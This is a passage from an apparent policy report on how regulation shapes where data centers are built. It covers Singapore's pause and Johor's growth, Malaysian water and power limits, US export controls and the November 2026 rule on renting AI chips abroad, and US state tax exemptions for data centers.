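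Since July 2022, Singapore has mainly released new capacity through competitions. To enter the first one, developers had to promise a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, according to IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022). This ratio divides a data center's total energy use by the energy its computers use, so at 1.3, cooling and other equipment use 30 percent as much energy as the computers. Of more than 20 proposals, four won a total of about 80 megawatts, according to the Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre-call* (2023).

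A second competition opened in December 2025 and tightened the ratio to 1.25, according to EDB's *Launch of second data centre* (2025). It again drew more than 20 proposals. In August 2026, four companies won 50 megawatts each, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026). They must build on Jurong Island, an industrial site, and get at least half of their power from green sources. The two competitions together released 280 megawatts, a little over half of what our 500-megawatt campus would need.

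### Johor's growth in megawatts

Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021, two years into the pause, according to the property consultancy JLL (2025). The market research firm DC Byte (2024) found that the total had passed 1,500 megawatts by February 2024, counting everything from working buildings to early plans. Its later reports, *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025) and *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025), separate working capacity from plans. For 2026, JLL estimated that planned projects would raise Johor's capacity eightfold to 7,000 megawatts, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report. That implies about 875 megawatts were running.

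| Date | Running in Johor | Running, under construction and planned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 MW | No figure |
| February 2024 | No figure | More than 1,500 MW |
| January 2025 | 397 MW | 3,782 MW |
| July 2025 | 487 MW | 5,775 MW |
| July 2026 | About 875 MW | 7,000 MW |

The right-hand column overstates the boom. In July 2025, 60 percent of the total was early-stage projects, which had not yet secured everything they needed to start building. Finished data centers also use less power than their owners ask for. Data centers across Malaysia drew 603 megawatts in June 2025, less than half of their declared demand, as Yong reported in *Data centers in Malaysia consume 50% of declared demand*. Even so, running capacity in Johor alone grew by hundreds of megawatts in four years, and by mid-2025 it was about half of Singapore's, which had taken decades to build.

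### Why a few dozen kilometers matter

Johor's main data center parks are less than 100 kilometers from Singapore. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so 100 kilometers of cable adds about one millisecond to a round trip. Users in Singapore will not notice the delay, and a cloud company can keep live copies of the same data on both sides of the strait. The cables can also run over land, an advantage that the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia noted in *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024). The Indonesian islands of Batam and Bintan are also close to Singapore but need undersea cables.

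DC Byte expects banks, high-security services and businesses that depend on direct links between networks to stay in Singapore, while energy-intensive clusters for training AI models move to neighboring countries. Training tolerates network delay because no user is waiting for an answer, so Johor's closeness to Singapore matters most for ordinary cloud services and for AI models that respond to users. A company that only wants to train models could choose any country with enough land and power.

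### How much of the boom the pause caused

Reuters put Johor's gain from the pause at US$35 billion, which seems to attribute all the investment to the pause. Consultancies list more causes. Knight Frank's *Malaysia Data Centre Research Report 2023* (2023) lists demand for cloud services and government programs alongside the pause. DC Byte cites Johor's land and power, official support and demand from the largest cloud companies, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

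The building boom in Johor looks more like a response to the shortage of permitted sites created by Singapore's pause than a search for a lenient regulator. The best evidence is that companies kept applying to build in Singapore, under conditions far stricter than Johor's. More than 20 proposals competed for 80 megawatts there in 2022, so most had to fail, and Johor was the obvious place to take a failed project. Microsoft and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, were among the winners, and all three companies have also invested in Johor.

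Singapore's approvals give a rough limit on how much data center capacity the pause displaced. At the earlier rate of 768 megawatts in five years, Singapore would have approved about 460 megawatts during a three-year pause, which is close to everything Johor had running in mid-2025. That estimate is probably low, because the five years included the start of the pause and approvals had been rising quickly. If approvals had grown by another factor of 2.5 over the next five years, as they had over the previous five, three years would have brought about 1,150 megawatts, or a fifth of Johor's total of 5,775. Because Singapore remained selective after the pause, we can also count all six years from 2019 to mid-2025, which raises the share to about 40 percent.

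The calculation leaves out the pause's indirect effect on later investment. The first companies to arrive in Johor brought builders, suppliers and fiber links that made it more attractive to others, so the pause may have led to more building than it displaced.

Batam, a partial comparison, was affected by the same pause, is also close to Singapore, and offers tax advantages as a special economic zone. In July 2025 it had 8 megawatts running and 463 in total, less than a tenth of Johor's total. The pause led developers to look for sites near Singapore but did not determine which neighbor they chose. Johor had more land and power ready, easier cable routes and a government that wanted the investment. pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* (2026) also lists low construction costs and low electricity tariffs.

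The timing suggests that AI was the main reason the boom grew so large. About three-quarters of Johor's July 2025 total appeared after February 2024, more than a year after Singapore lifted the pause and OpenAI released ChatGPT. An executive at Princeton Digital Group, which built quickly in Johor, told The Edge Singapore that both the pause and the AI surge had driven its project there. Campuses in Johor typically range from 200 to 300 megawatts, while Singapore has offered each winning applicant at most 50, so many of the large AI projects would probably not have fitted in Singapore even without a pause.

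The pause therefore probably explains why the first wave of projects went to Johor, and perhaps much of the data center capacity running there by 2025. It explains much less of the plans for thousands more megawatts.

Ireland also restricted data centers, but its developers had no equivalent of Johor. In 2021, its energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether a project was in a constrained area, such as Dublin, and whether it would bring its own generation. The nearest land under another government is in Northern Ireland, roughly 100 kilometers from Dublin. A developer who moved there would have had a different planning authority but drawn on the same wholesale electricity market, which covers the whole island.

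### Johor sets its own limits

Johor and the Malaysian government began tightening their own rules in 2024. Malaysiakini's *Govt restricting non-AI data centres amid energy concerns, says PM* reported that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim later told parliament the government had stopped applications from data centers that had no AI or other advanced technology and came mainly for cheap water and power. Electricity tariffs rose in July 2025.

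In November 2025, Johor stopped approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centers. According to w.media's *Johor stops approving Tier 1 and Tier 2 data centers* (2025), state officials said these used 200 times as much water as the higher tiers, which typically use 200,000 liters a day. That would come to 40 million liters a day for a single data center, more than the 28.68 million liters a day that all the data centers in Johor and two other states used together in January 2026. The industry's tiers normally measure how well a building keeps running when equipment fails, not how much water it uses. Large cloud companies generally build to the higher tiers, so the ban probably blocked few serious projects.

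Other limits had more effect. AsiaNews' *Johor State halts development of water-based data centres until 2027* reports that Johor also asked companies to put off expanding water-based cooling until mid-2027. The state's chief minister said in Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026) that by November 2026 Johor had approved 21 million liters of treated water a day for data centers, which had initially requested 73 million.

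Many developers changed their cooling systems, as Beale did near Tucson. The Chinese company ZDATA told Reuters that it runs its Johor data center entirely on treated wastewater, and Japan's NTT plans a closed cooling loop. AirTrunk is helping build a recycled-water system for its campuses.

In December 2026, Malaysia's digital ministry said that new data centers must get at least 30 percent of their energy from renewable sources. They also pay a load connection charge of RM89.64 per kilowatt, up from RM8.50, according to Free Malaysia Today's *New data centre projects subject to higher load connection charge* (2026). For a 500-megawatt campus, the new charge would be about RM45 million (roughly US$11 million), which is small beside the cost of the campus if paid once but a serious expense if paid every month. Data centers now use about 7 percent of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity, the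 same share they had reached in Singapore during its pause.

Authority is also divided in Malaysia, where state governments can approve projects that depend on the national power supply. In October 2026, a federal minister warned the states against promising data centers too much water and said they sometimes approved projects without considering how much was available (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). A federal task force now reviews every application.

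### Whether building moved on again

Developers have not yet left Malaysia in any visible numbers. In February 2026, the investment ministry said that water shortages had not delayed any data center investment or put any at risk of moving abroad, according to EdgeProp's *No postponement of data centre investments due to water supply constraints* (2026). This was weak evidence, because the ministry's job is to attract investors and Johor's restrictions were only three months old. But later figures are consistent with it. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, Mustaffa (2026) reported in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. New American limits on AI chips may do more to slow projects there than Johor's water rules have.

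Nicholas Tuan, an analyst at the property firm Savills, told Reuters that he was seeing more activity and inquiries about Thailand, where developers are building larger campuses in the south. He also called Johor one of the most stable places to build. The inquiries may not become projects, and Thailand is too far from Singapore to replace Johor for services that need fast responses, though it is a more plausible substitute for AI training. If Malaysia's rules push building elsewhere, training campuses will probably move first.

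Developers can also move within Malaysia. Selangor, the country's richest state, has not banned any type of data center, but it requires 30 percent local content in areas such as chip design and cooling. A developer that cannot get enough water in Johor could accept that requirement and build in Selangor, under the same federal government.

### A joint zone without joint limits

In January 2025, Singapore and Malaysia signed an agreement on a special economic zone covering part of Johor, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Breakdown of Updates on Companies* (2025). DC Byte lists the zone's main attractions for data centers as a corporate tax rate of 5 percent for 15 years, simpler regulation, and RM5 billion from Malaysia for infrastructure. The boom began before the zone, with about 26 operators already active in Johor. The zone helps Singaporean companies expand there. Singtel, for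 example, is developing a campus with Telekom Malaysia that could reach 200 megawatts.

None of these terms sets a common efficiency standard or divides a regional total of power and water between the two sides. A developer that loses a competition in Singapore, where the latest winners must use at least 50 percent green power, can take its plans to Johor, where the minimum is 30 percent. In 2023 Singapore's government praised the winning companies for linking their sites to data centers abroad that would complement Singapore's capacity, rather than treating development abroad as a failure of its policy.

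That arrangement eases Singapore's shortage of land and power but does less for the climate goals the government also cited. When a data center moves to Johor, the emissions from its electricity count toward Malaysia's total, but they still warm the planet. Emissions may also rise, because Singapore's data centers had power usage effectiveness about 5 to 10 percent better than that of others in the Asia-Pacific region, according to MCI.

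Singapore and Malaysia have also been working on trade in renewable electricity, the law firm Mallesons reported in *Can the data centre goldrush go green*. Such trade could let Singapore import clean power for its data centers. But Johor's data centers now need renewable power too, so they will compete with Singapore for the same supply unless Malaysia generates more.

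## Controls on AI chips and computing rented abroad

Johor can limit a data center's water, and Malaysia's federal government sets the price the data center pays for power. But the most advanced AI chips inside are mostly American designs, and the United States claims authority over them wherever they go. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this authority through export controls. Until November 2026, these controls restricted buying a chip much more than renting time on one.

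### How the controls follow a chip

Whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. BIS classifies AI chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore about 15,800, above the 4,800 at which the strictest category starts.

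These rules still apply after the chip leaves the United States. Sending it from Malaysia to China is a "reexport", and passing it to another company inside Malaysia is an "in-country transfer". Either may need an American license. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, and many never enter the United States, but BIS also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

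The controls also depend on the buyer's nationality. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a company based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo needs a license, even if the delivery address is in Singapore. The same applies if only the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those places, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by having a Malaysian subsidiary buy the chips.

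It could still rent them. A cloud company keeps the chips in its own building, while the customer sends data and code over a network and gets results back. The chips do not change hands or cross a border, so the ordinary license requirement did not apply. In May 2025, BIS warned providers that they might need a license if they knew a customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial work remained lawful. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained that China could dodge the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

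### From three tiers to individual deals

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies would have faced few limits, and countries under arms embargoes, including China, would have remained largely cut off. Most other countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states, would each have had a cap of roughly 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, though approved companies would have had ways to exceed it. The rule would also have controlled exports of some AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

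The caps would have limited renting indirectly, because a country with fewer chips has fewer to rent out. But in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but had not decided what that would be, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, leaving companies unsure for eighteen months which parts still applied.

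In the meantime, the Trump administration decided country by country and company by company. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Gulf companies had to negotiate for these individual licenses, and the American government could ask for something in return, whereas under the tier system they would have known their country's limit in advance.

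In May 2026, the administration also loosened controls on China itself by licensing sales there of the H200, an older and weaker chip than the Blackwell. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that those sales made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter. Nvidia said the licenses had not generated much interest. Chinese firms may have held back because they could rent better chips abroad, though Beijing's wish to promote Chinese chips may have mattered as much.

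### Renting in Malaysia and Indonesia

The best-documented cases of Chinese firms using American chips in Southeast Asia come from the Wall Street Journal. In June 2025, the newspaper reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training an AI model, and the company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center to process the data.

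In November 2025, the newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, in servers owned by the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat. In March 2026, the Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a cloud company called Aolani.

All three arrangements appear to have been lawful at the time, and they are good evidence that rules can change where computing happens. Carrying training data to another country by plane makes little sense for a company that can get the same chips at home. ByteDance's case is less clear, because it has many users in Southeast Asia and would want some computing power near them anyway.

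Smuggling means moving the chips themselves to a buyer or country that American rules forbid, usually with false paperwork. Roll Call reported that advanced chips had reached China through third countries and that the Trump administration had tried to stop this trade in Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use servers they bought. Singapore's law minister said that the servers were worth about US$390 million and had gone on to Malaysia, and that investigators did not know whether they had stayed there. Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips since July 2025.

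Smuggling chips and renting them abroad require different remedies. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds smuggling on a large scale and assesses ways to verify where a chip is. Such a check could reveal that a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur is in Shenzhen. It would not detect renting, because a rented chip is where its owner declared it to be. To police renting, a government needs to know who is using the chip, and usually only the data center's operator knows that.

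### The November 2026 rule

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on rented computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. BIS must still consider public comments, due by January 19, 2027, so details could change.

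The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad if the sender knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS decides applications case by case. It set the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP, which equals about 760 H100s or 330 Blackwells. INF Tech's arrangement in Jakarta was about seven times that threshold, and ByteDance's plan in Malaysia was over a hundred times.

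The threshold is low compared with the size of new data centers. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so 760 of them need about one megawatt, or 0.2 percent of our 500-megawatt campus. BIS adds together "linked" data centers, which share work and data as one system, but a Chinese firm could still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. That would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work for answering users' questions, which needs far fewer chips at a time.

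The table shows what changed for a Chinese firm. "License" means that someone in the supply chain must get one from BIS.

| What the firm wants | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips in China | License | License |
| Chips for its own subsidiary's data center in Malaysia | License | License |
| Rented computing in Malaysia, below 12 million TPP | No license for the renting | No license for the renting |
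| Rented computing in Malaysia, above 12 million TPP | No license, unless the provider knew of a weapons or military intelligence use | License, except for commercial recommender systems |
| Chips moved from Malaysia to China without a license | Smuggling | Smuggling |

The exception for recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, could be hard to police. ByteDance runs one of the world's best-known recommender systems and also develops AI models, and the same chips can do both. To apply the exception, an operator would have to know what its customer's programs were doing, but cloud customers generally expect their provider not to look.

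Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening their next shipment of chips, so an operator that needs no more American chips would have less to fear, but few operators in a growing market are in that position. Under the rule, an operator that starts serving a Chinese customer after receiving its chips needs a license for the change of use. That reasoning is harder to apply to an operator whose Chinese customers arrived before the rule existed, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about such earlier arrangements contestable.

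The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Microsoft could therefore bring chips to its Johor data centers without a license, while chips for the campus that Singtel and Telekom Malaysia are developing nearby would need one. BIS said it might punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions or a lower status under the export control system. This puts pressure on governments, which control the land and power that data centers use, to police the data centers in their countries.

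The rule controls exports, so it appears not to cover chips that never left the United States. A Chinese firm that now needs a license to rent a thousand Blackwells in Johor might be able to rent them in Virginia without one, subject to the older limits on military uses.

Authority over the rule is also divided within the American government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must now interpret and enforce the rule and handle licensing under it, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

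### Bills in Congress

Congress may soon settle some of these matters by statute, which a later administration could not withdraw as easily as BIS withdrew the tiers. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach three export-control bills to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

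The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved 42 to 0, would require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose this requirement (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). A third bill would press allies such as the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and would apply American rules to companies from countries that refuse.

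None of the three focuses on renting. In January 2026, the House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access directly instead of through the chip's export. The milder Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

Industry groups have lobbied against the defense bill measures. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, argued that location tracking would reinforce the perception that American products "cannot be trusted", Roll Call reported. China's government also criticized the measures when lawmakers moved to add them in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

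### Who runs the data centers outside the United States

The operator's nationality matters if the operator is the one that knows who is using a chip. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to count the data centers that American companies run outside the United States.

In mid-2024, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They followed the links to news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and searched by hand where the tool found nothing clear. They recorded up to 26 facts about each project and checked every entry themselves. They listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

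The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided the cloud service, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclosed their number of chips, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
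| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for 48 percent of the investment, because their projects are much larger. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates that 54 percent of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. The researchers added 48 percent of the other 46 percent and concluded that the United States could claim authority, by location or operator, over about 76 percent of global capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

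The figure could be too low or too high. The researchers could not name an operator for 36 percent of the investment. If American companies operated all of that, the total would be about 93 percent. But public information about China is scarce, so the list probably leaves out many projects there with no American operator. If a third of the capacity outside the United States were in China with no American operator, and American companies operated 48 percent of the rest, the total would fall to about 69 percent.

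The researchers' method may also have skewed the list. They asked about partnerships with large companies, and American cloud companies tend to announce their plans with a dollar figure, while many smaller projects had no known value and so added nothing to the weighted shares. The list includes planned projects that may never open. It also ends in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the planned building in Johor and before the Gulf licenses. American operators probably do run a large share of the capacity abroad, but the exact percentage is not reliable enough to base policy on.

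### When two governments claim the same data center

Richardson and colleagues distinguish two grounds for a government's authority over a data center. Under the *territorial principle*, a state may regulate what happens on its land or has substantial effects there. Under the *nationality principle*, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Malaysia has authority over an American company's data center in Johor because the data center is in Malaysia, and the United States has some authority because the company is American. Under the November rule, the United States bases its authority on the chip, so the rule applies even to an Indonesian operator outside the United States, such as Indosat.

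International law does not automatically rank these claims. When they conflict, the outcome depends on which government can enforce its order, whether the company cooperates, and whether the two governments have an agreement. The best precedent began in 2013, when American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland and Microsoft refused. The dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. The Act requires American providers to comply with orders for data they control, wherever they store it. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order if complying would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain signed the first such agreement in 2019.

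Computing power would be harder to handle this way. A company can copy emails from a server in Dublin without interrupting anything. If the United States ordered an American operator in Johor to cut off a customer, the customer would notice at once and could ask Malaysia's government or courts to order the service restored. If they did, the operator would have to break one country's law. It would probably obey the United States, where it has its headquarters, most of its assets and its supply of chips. But Malaysia could withdraw the operator's permits, raise its charges or favor other companies for the next project. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States will have to negotiate such claims with host governments.

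### Would countries build their own industry?

The main objection to relying on operators is that it gives other countries a reason to stop using them. Governments already worry about depending on foreign computing. India's data center policy and the European Commission's AI plan present domestic data centers as a matter of national interest. If Washington used American cloud companies to police customers abroad, more governments might insist on local operators, and the United States would lose the influence it was trying to use. Richardson and colleagues see a similar risk in chip controls, because foreign buyers may switch to substitutes over time.

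Defenders reply that substitution is slow and expensive, and some of the review's findings support them. Projects run by domestic companies make up only 11 percent of the investment on its list, and every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs. About 12 percent of all projects had reported a serious setback, such as a delay, a cancellation or a shortage of customers, and the rate was 30 percent in Malaysia. The usual causes were politics and regulation in the host country, or too little money, energy, skilled labor or chips. The review did not compare setback rates by operator, so these figures do not show that domestic projects fail more often than American ones.

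The reply is stronger for chips than for operators. Making chips as good as Nvidia's takes designers, factories and equipment that even China has struggled to match after years of heavy spending. Setting up a domestic operator is easier, because a country can hire engineers and buy American chips, as Indosat did. Within a few years, it could have a domestic data center that is not subject to authority based on the operator's nationality, though the controls on the chips would still apply.

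The November rule makes that choice harder, because a local operator in the five listed countries now needs a license that an American competitor does not. In the short run, more of the new capacity in Southeast Asia will probably go to American companies, which the United States can regulate directly. The rule also gives Malaysia and its neighbors a concrete example of the dependence they want to avoid, and it gives Chinese chipmakers a better argument for selling to them.

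## How much rules decide where data centers are built

In most of the eight cases, developers or their customers benefited from a gap between authorities, but they rarely moved a data center to do so.

| Case | What differed between authorities | What the company could move or reclassify | What it did | Has anyone closed the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERC's orders on large loads | Six grid operators must justify or change their rules; utilities in most of the Southeast need not | The site, and the number of utilities it asked | Filed duplicate requests | Not yet; FERC has not ruled on the November plans |
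| PJM's curtailment plan | No authority could refuse a data center because the region lacked power plants | Nothing; it could stay where it was | Connected without bringing new supply | No; FERC rejected most of the plan |
| Susquehanna | A campus behind the plant's meter avoided grid charges that other customers paid | The campus's legal category | Co-located, then became an ordinary grid customer | Mostly, within PJM |
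| Ohio and Texas | AEP Ohio required long contracts and high minimum bills; Texas required security and emergency power cuts | Its requests, before it built anything | Dropped most requests in Ohio; no known project moved | Partly; state terms are converging |
| Project Blue | Tucson controlled city water; the county and state controlled the land sale, zoning and power contract | The cooling system and water source | Kept the site and switched to air cooling | Partly; the county is considering new rules |
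| xAI | Shelby County capped turbine emissions; Mississippi called the turbines exempt | The turbines | Put them across the state line, for reasons still in dispute | Partly; a judge rejected the "mobile" label |
| Singapore and Johor | Singapore stopped new data centers; Johor wanted them | Projects that did not have to be in Singapore | Built in Johor and kept applying in Singapore | Partly; Johor now limits water use |
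| AI chips | The United States restricted buying advanced chips more than renting them | The place where the computing ran | Rented chips in Malaysia and Indonesia | Mostly, for large rentals |

Singapore is the only case in which companies clearly put whole data centers in another jurisdiction because of a rule, mainly because Singapore had too few permitted sites. The Chinese AI firms moved their computing but did not have to build anything. Beale, Talen and Amazon kept their sites and changed the water supply or the electrical connection.

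The evidence is mixed on how much money matters. Requests for power in AEP Ohio's territory fell by four-fifths after developers had to pay for studies and sign long contracts. At Susquehanna, Amazon lost an arrangement that opponents valued at up to $140 million a year, but then agreed to buy twice as much power. The difference is probably that many of the Ohio requests had no real project behind them, while Amazon had a use for the power.

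Refusals also had different effects. Singapore's pause sent projects across the strait, but Project Blue stayed at the same site after Tucson's vote. Singapore controlled the land, which every data center needs, whereas Tucson controlled only the city's water, for which the developer, Beale, found a substitute.

Eight cases are too few to show how common any of this is. They also omit developers that ruled out a state before filing anything, because those decisions leave no public record, whereas fights over a site attract reporters and lawsuits. Evidence on where companies build, and on what they say about their choices, can reveal some of these unrecorded decisions.

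### Tax exemptions

The most-studied difference among American states is how they tax data center equipment. A large data center buys servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars and replaces them about every five years, so a sales tax on servers is a large recurring cost. In 2008, Virginia became the seventh state to exempt servers from sales tax. By 2024, 34 states had an exemption and four more had no sales tax, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission. The Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026) counts at least 38 states with tax incentives specifically for data centers.

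The tax exemptions have become expensive. Ohio's governor said the state had lost $1.6 billion in revenue instead of the projected $136 million, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*. Texas gives up more than $1 billion a year, Cobler and Mahajan (2026) reported in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*.

In March 2026, more than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their tax exemptions for data centers (Moore, *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks*, 2026). Ohio stopped granting its exemption, a change that TechRadar calls a repeal and the National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* calls a moratorium. Illinois paused its program indefinitely. Arizona's budget freezes its exemption through 2029 (Priest, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, 2026). On July 1, Washington ended its exemption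 for replacement servers and for data centers that qualified by refurbishing a building (Venable, *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*, 2026). Virginia kept its exemption but adopted the first statewide tax on data centers' electricity use (Taylor, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, 2026).

Estimates of how much building the exemptions attract vary widely. JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) gives the highest, up to 90 percent. Economists at the University of Virginia compared the tax that data centers had avoided between 2010 and 2017, about $400 million, with the estimated cost of operating those data centers for 20 years, and found that the exemption came to 21 percent of that cost. They then applied a scale that Timothy Bartik, also an economist, had developed from incentives across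 the country, which converts an incentive's share of costs into the share of business activity it probably caused.

JLARC warned that the method considers only cost and that nobody can verify executives' motives. The companies said more narrowly in interviews that the exemption tipped the balance between sites with similar costs.

Georgia's estimate is much lower. According to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), University of Georgia researchers concluded that 30 percent of the state's data centers exist because of its exemption. The exemption cost the state $474.2 million in fiscal 2025. A 2018 study by the Upjohn Institute, where Bartik works, estimated that business incentives in general changed 2 to 25 percent of companies' decisions, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026).

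The Virginia figure is probably too high, but data center exemptions should matter more than ordinary incentives, because few others are worth a fifth of a company's operating costs. The effect also depends on what other states do. While some 38 states leave this equipment untaxed, a state needs the exemption just to match its rivals. If every state restored the tax, developers could not avoid it by moving within the country. TechRadar cites an estimate that data centers' costs would rise by upwards of 7 percent, which might reduce building somewhat but would give no state an advantage.

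Tax breaks also do little to attract data centers to places that lack the basic requirements for them. Washington extended its exemption to three urban counties in 2022, and the Washington State Legislature's auditors found that companies had used it to save $42.4 million while refurbishing buildings there, but not to build any new data centers. Virginia lowered its requirements for distressed areas in 2020, and very few data centers there qualified. JLARC points out that many of those areas lack 230-kilovolt lines or large, flat sites near such lines.

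### What companies say and where they build

For its 2024 report, JLARC's staff held more than 250 interviews with over 150 stakeholders, including data center companies, residents, officials and utilities. The main factors in choosing a site were power, land, skilled workers, customers' needs, costs, the regulatory climate and the sales tax exemption. The companies had a reason to stress the exemption, since legislators were considering whether to extend it beyond 2035. They told JLARC that they usually compare sites by the cost of owning them over 15 to 20 years, so a tax break that might soon expire is worth much less to them.

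*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), a statistical study of electricity prices, notes that trade publications consistently name "speed-to-power" as the dominant factor in where data centers are built. The study also contains evidence that highway routes planned decades ago influence location. It uses the original plan for the Interstate highway system to predict where data centers would go, because the plan does not depend on recent electricity prices. The plan is still correlated with where companies add data center capacity after the study accounts for other differences such as population and economic output. Fiber-optic cables often follow highways, and a state regulator cannot change where either runs in time to influence a project.

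Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, describes power as the main constraint on choosing a site, but her statistical results are less clear. She compared data center floor area with new power plants in American counties from 2010 to 2024. Counties did not add power plants unusually fast in the years before their first data center. Her estimate of new capacity rises sharply three years after it, but is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Ma concludes that abundant power is not the main reason developers build where they do. However, she counted newly added plants, and a developer in a hurry cares more about spare capacity on existing lines.

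Companies also seem to have different priorities. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used language models to analyze corporate reports, policy documents and news coverage about six large technology companies. They found that Microsoft and Oracle mostly expand where regulation and tax incentives are favorable, while Google and Meta look for renewable power and good network connections. The method can detect only reasons stated in these documents, so it may miss motives that companies don't disclose. If the pattern is right, a change in a state's tax law could drive away one company and barely affect another.

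### What six months are worth

*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) reports that new requests for AI data centers generally exceed 100 megawatts. Suppose a site of that size could open six months sooner under the stricter of two tariffs. Speed would matter more than the strictness of the tariff if opening six months earlier were worth more than the stricter tariff's extra cost.

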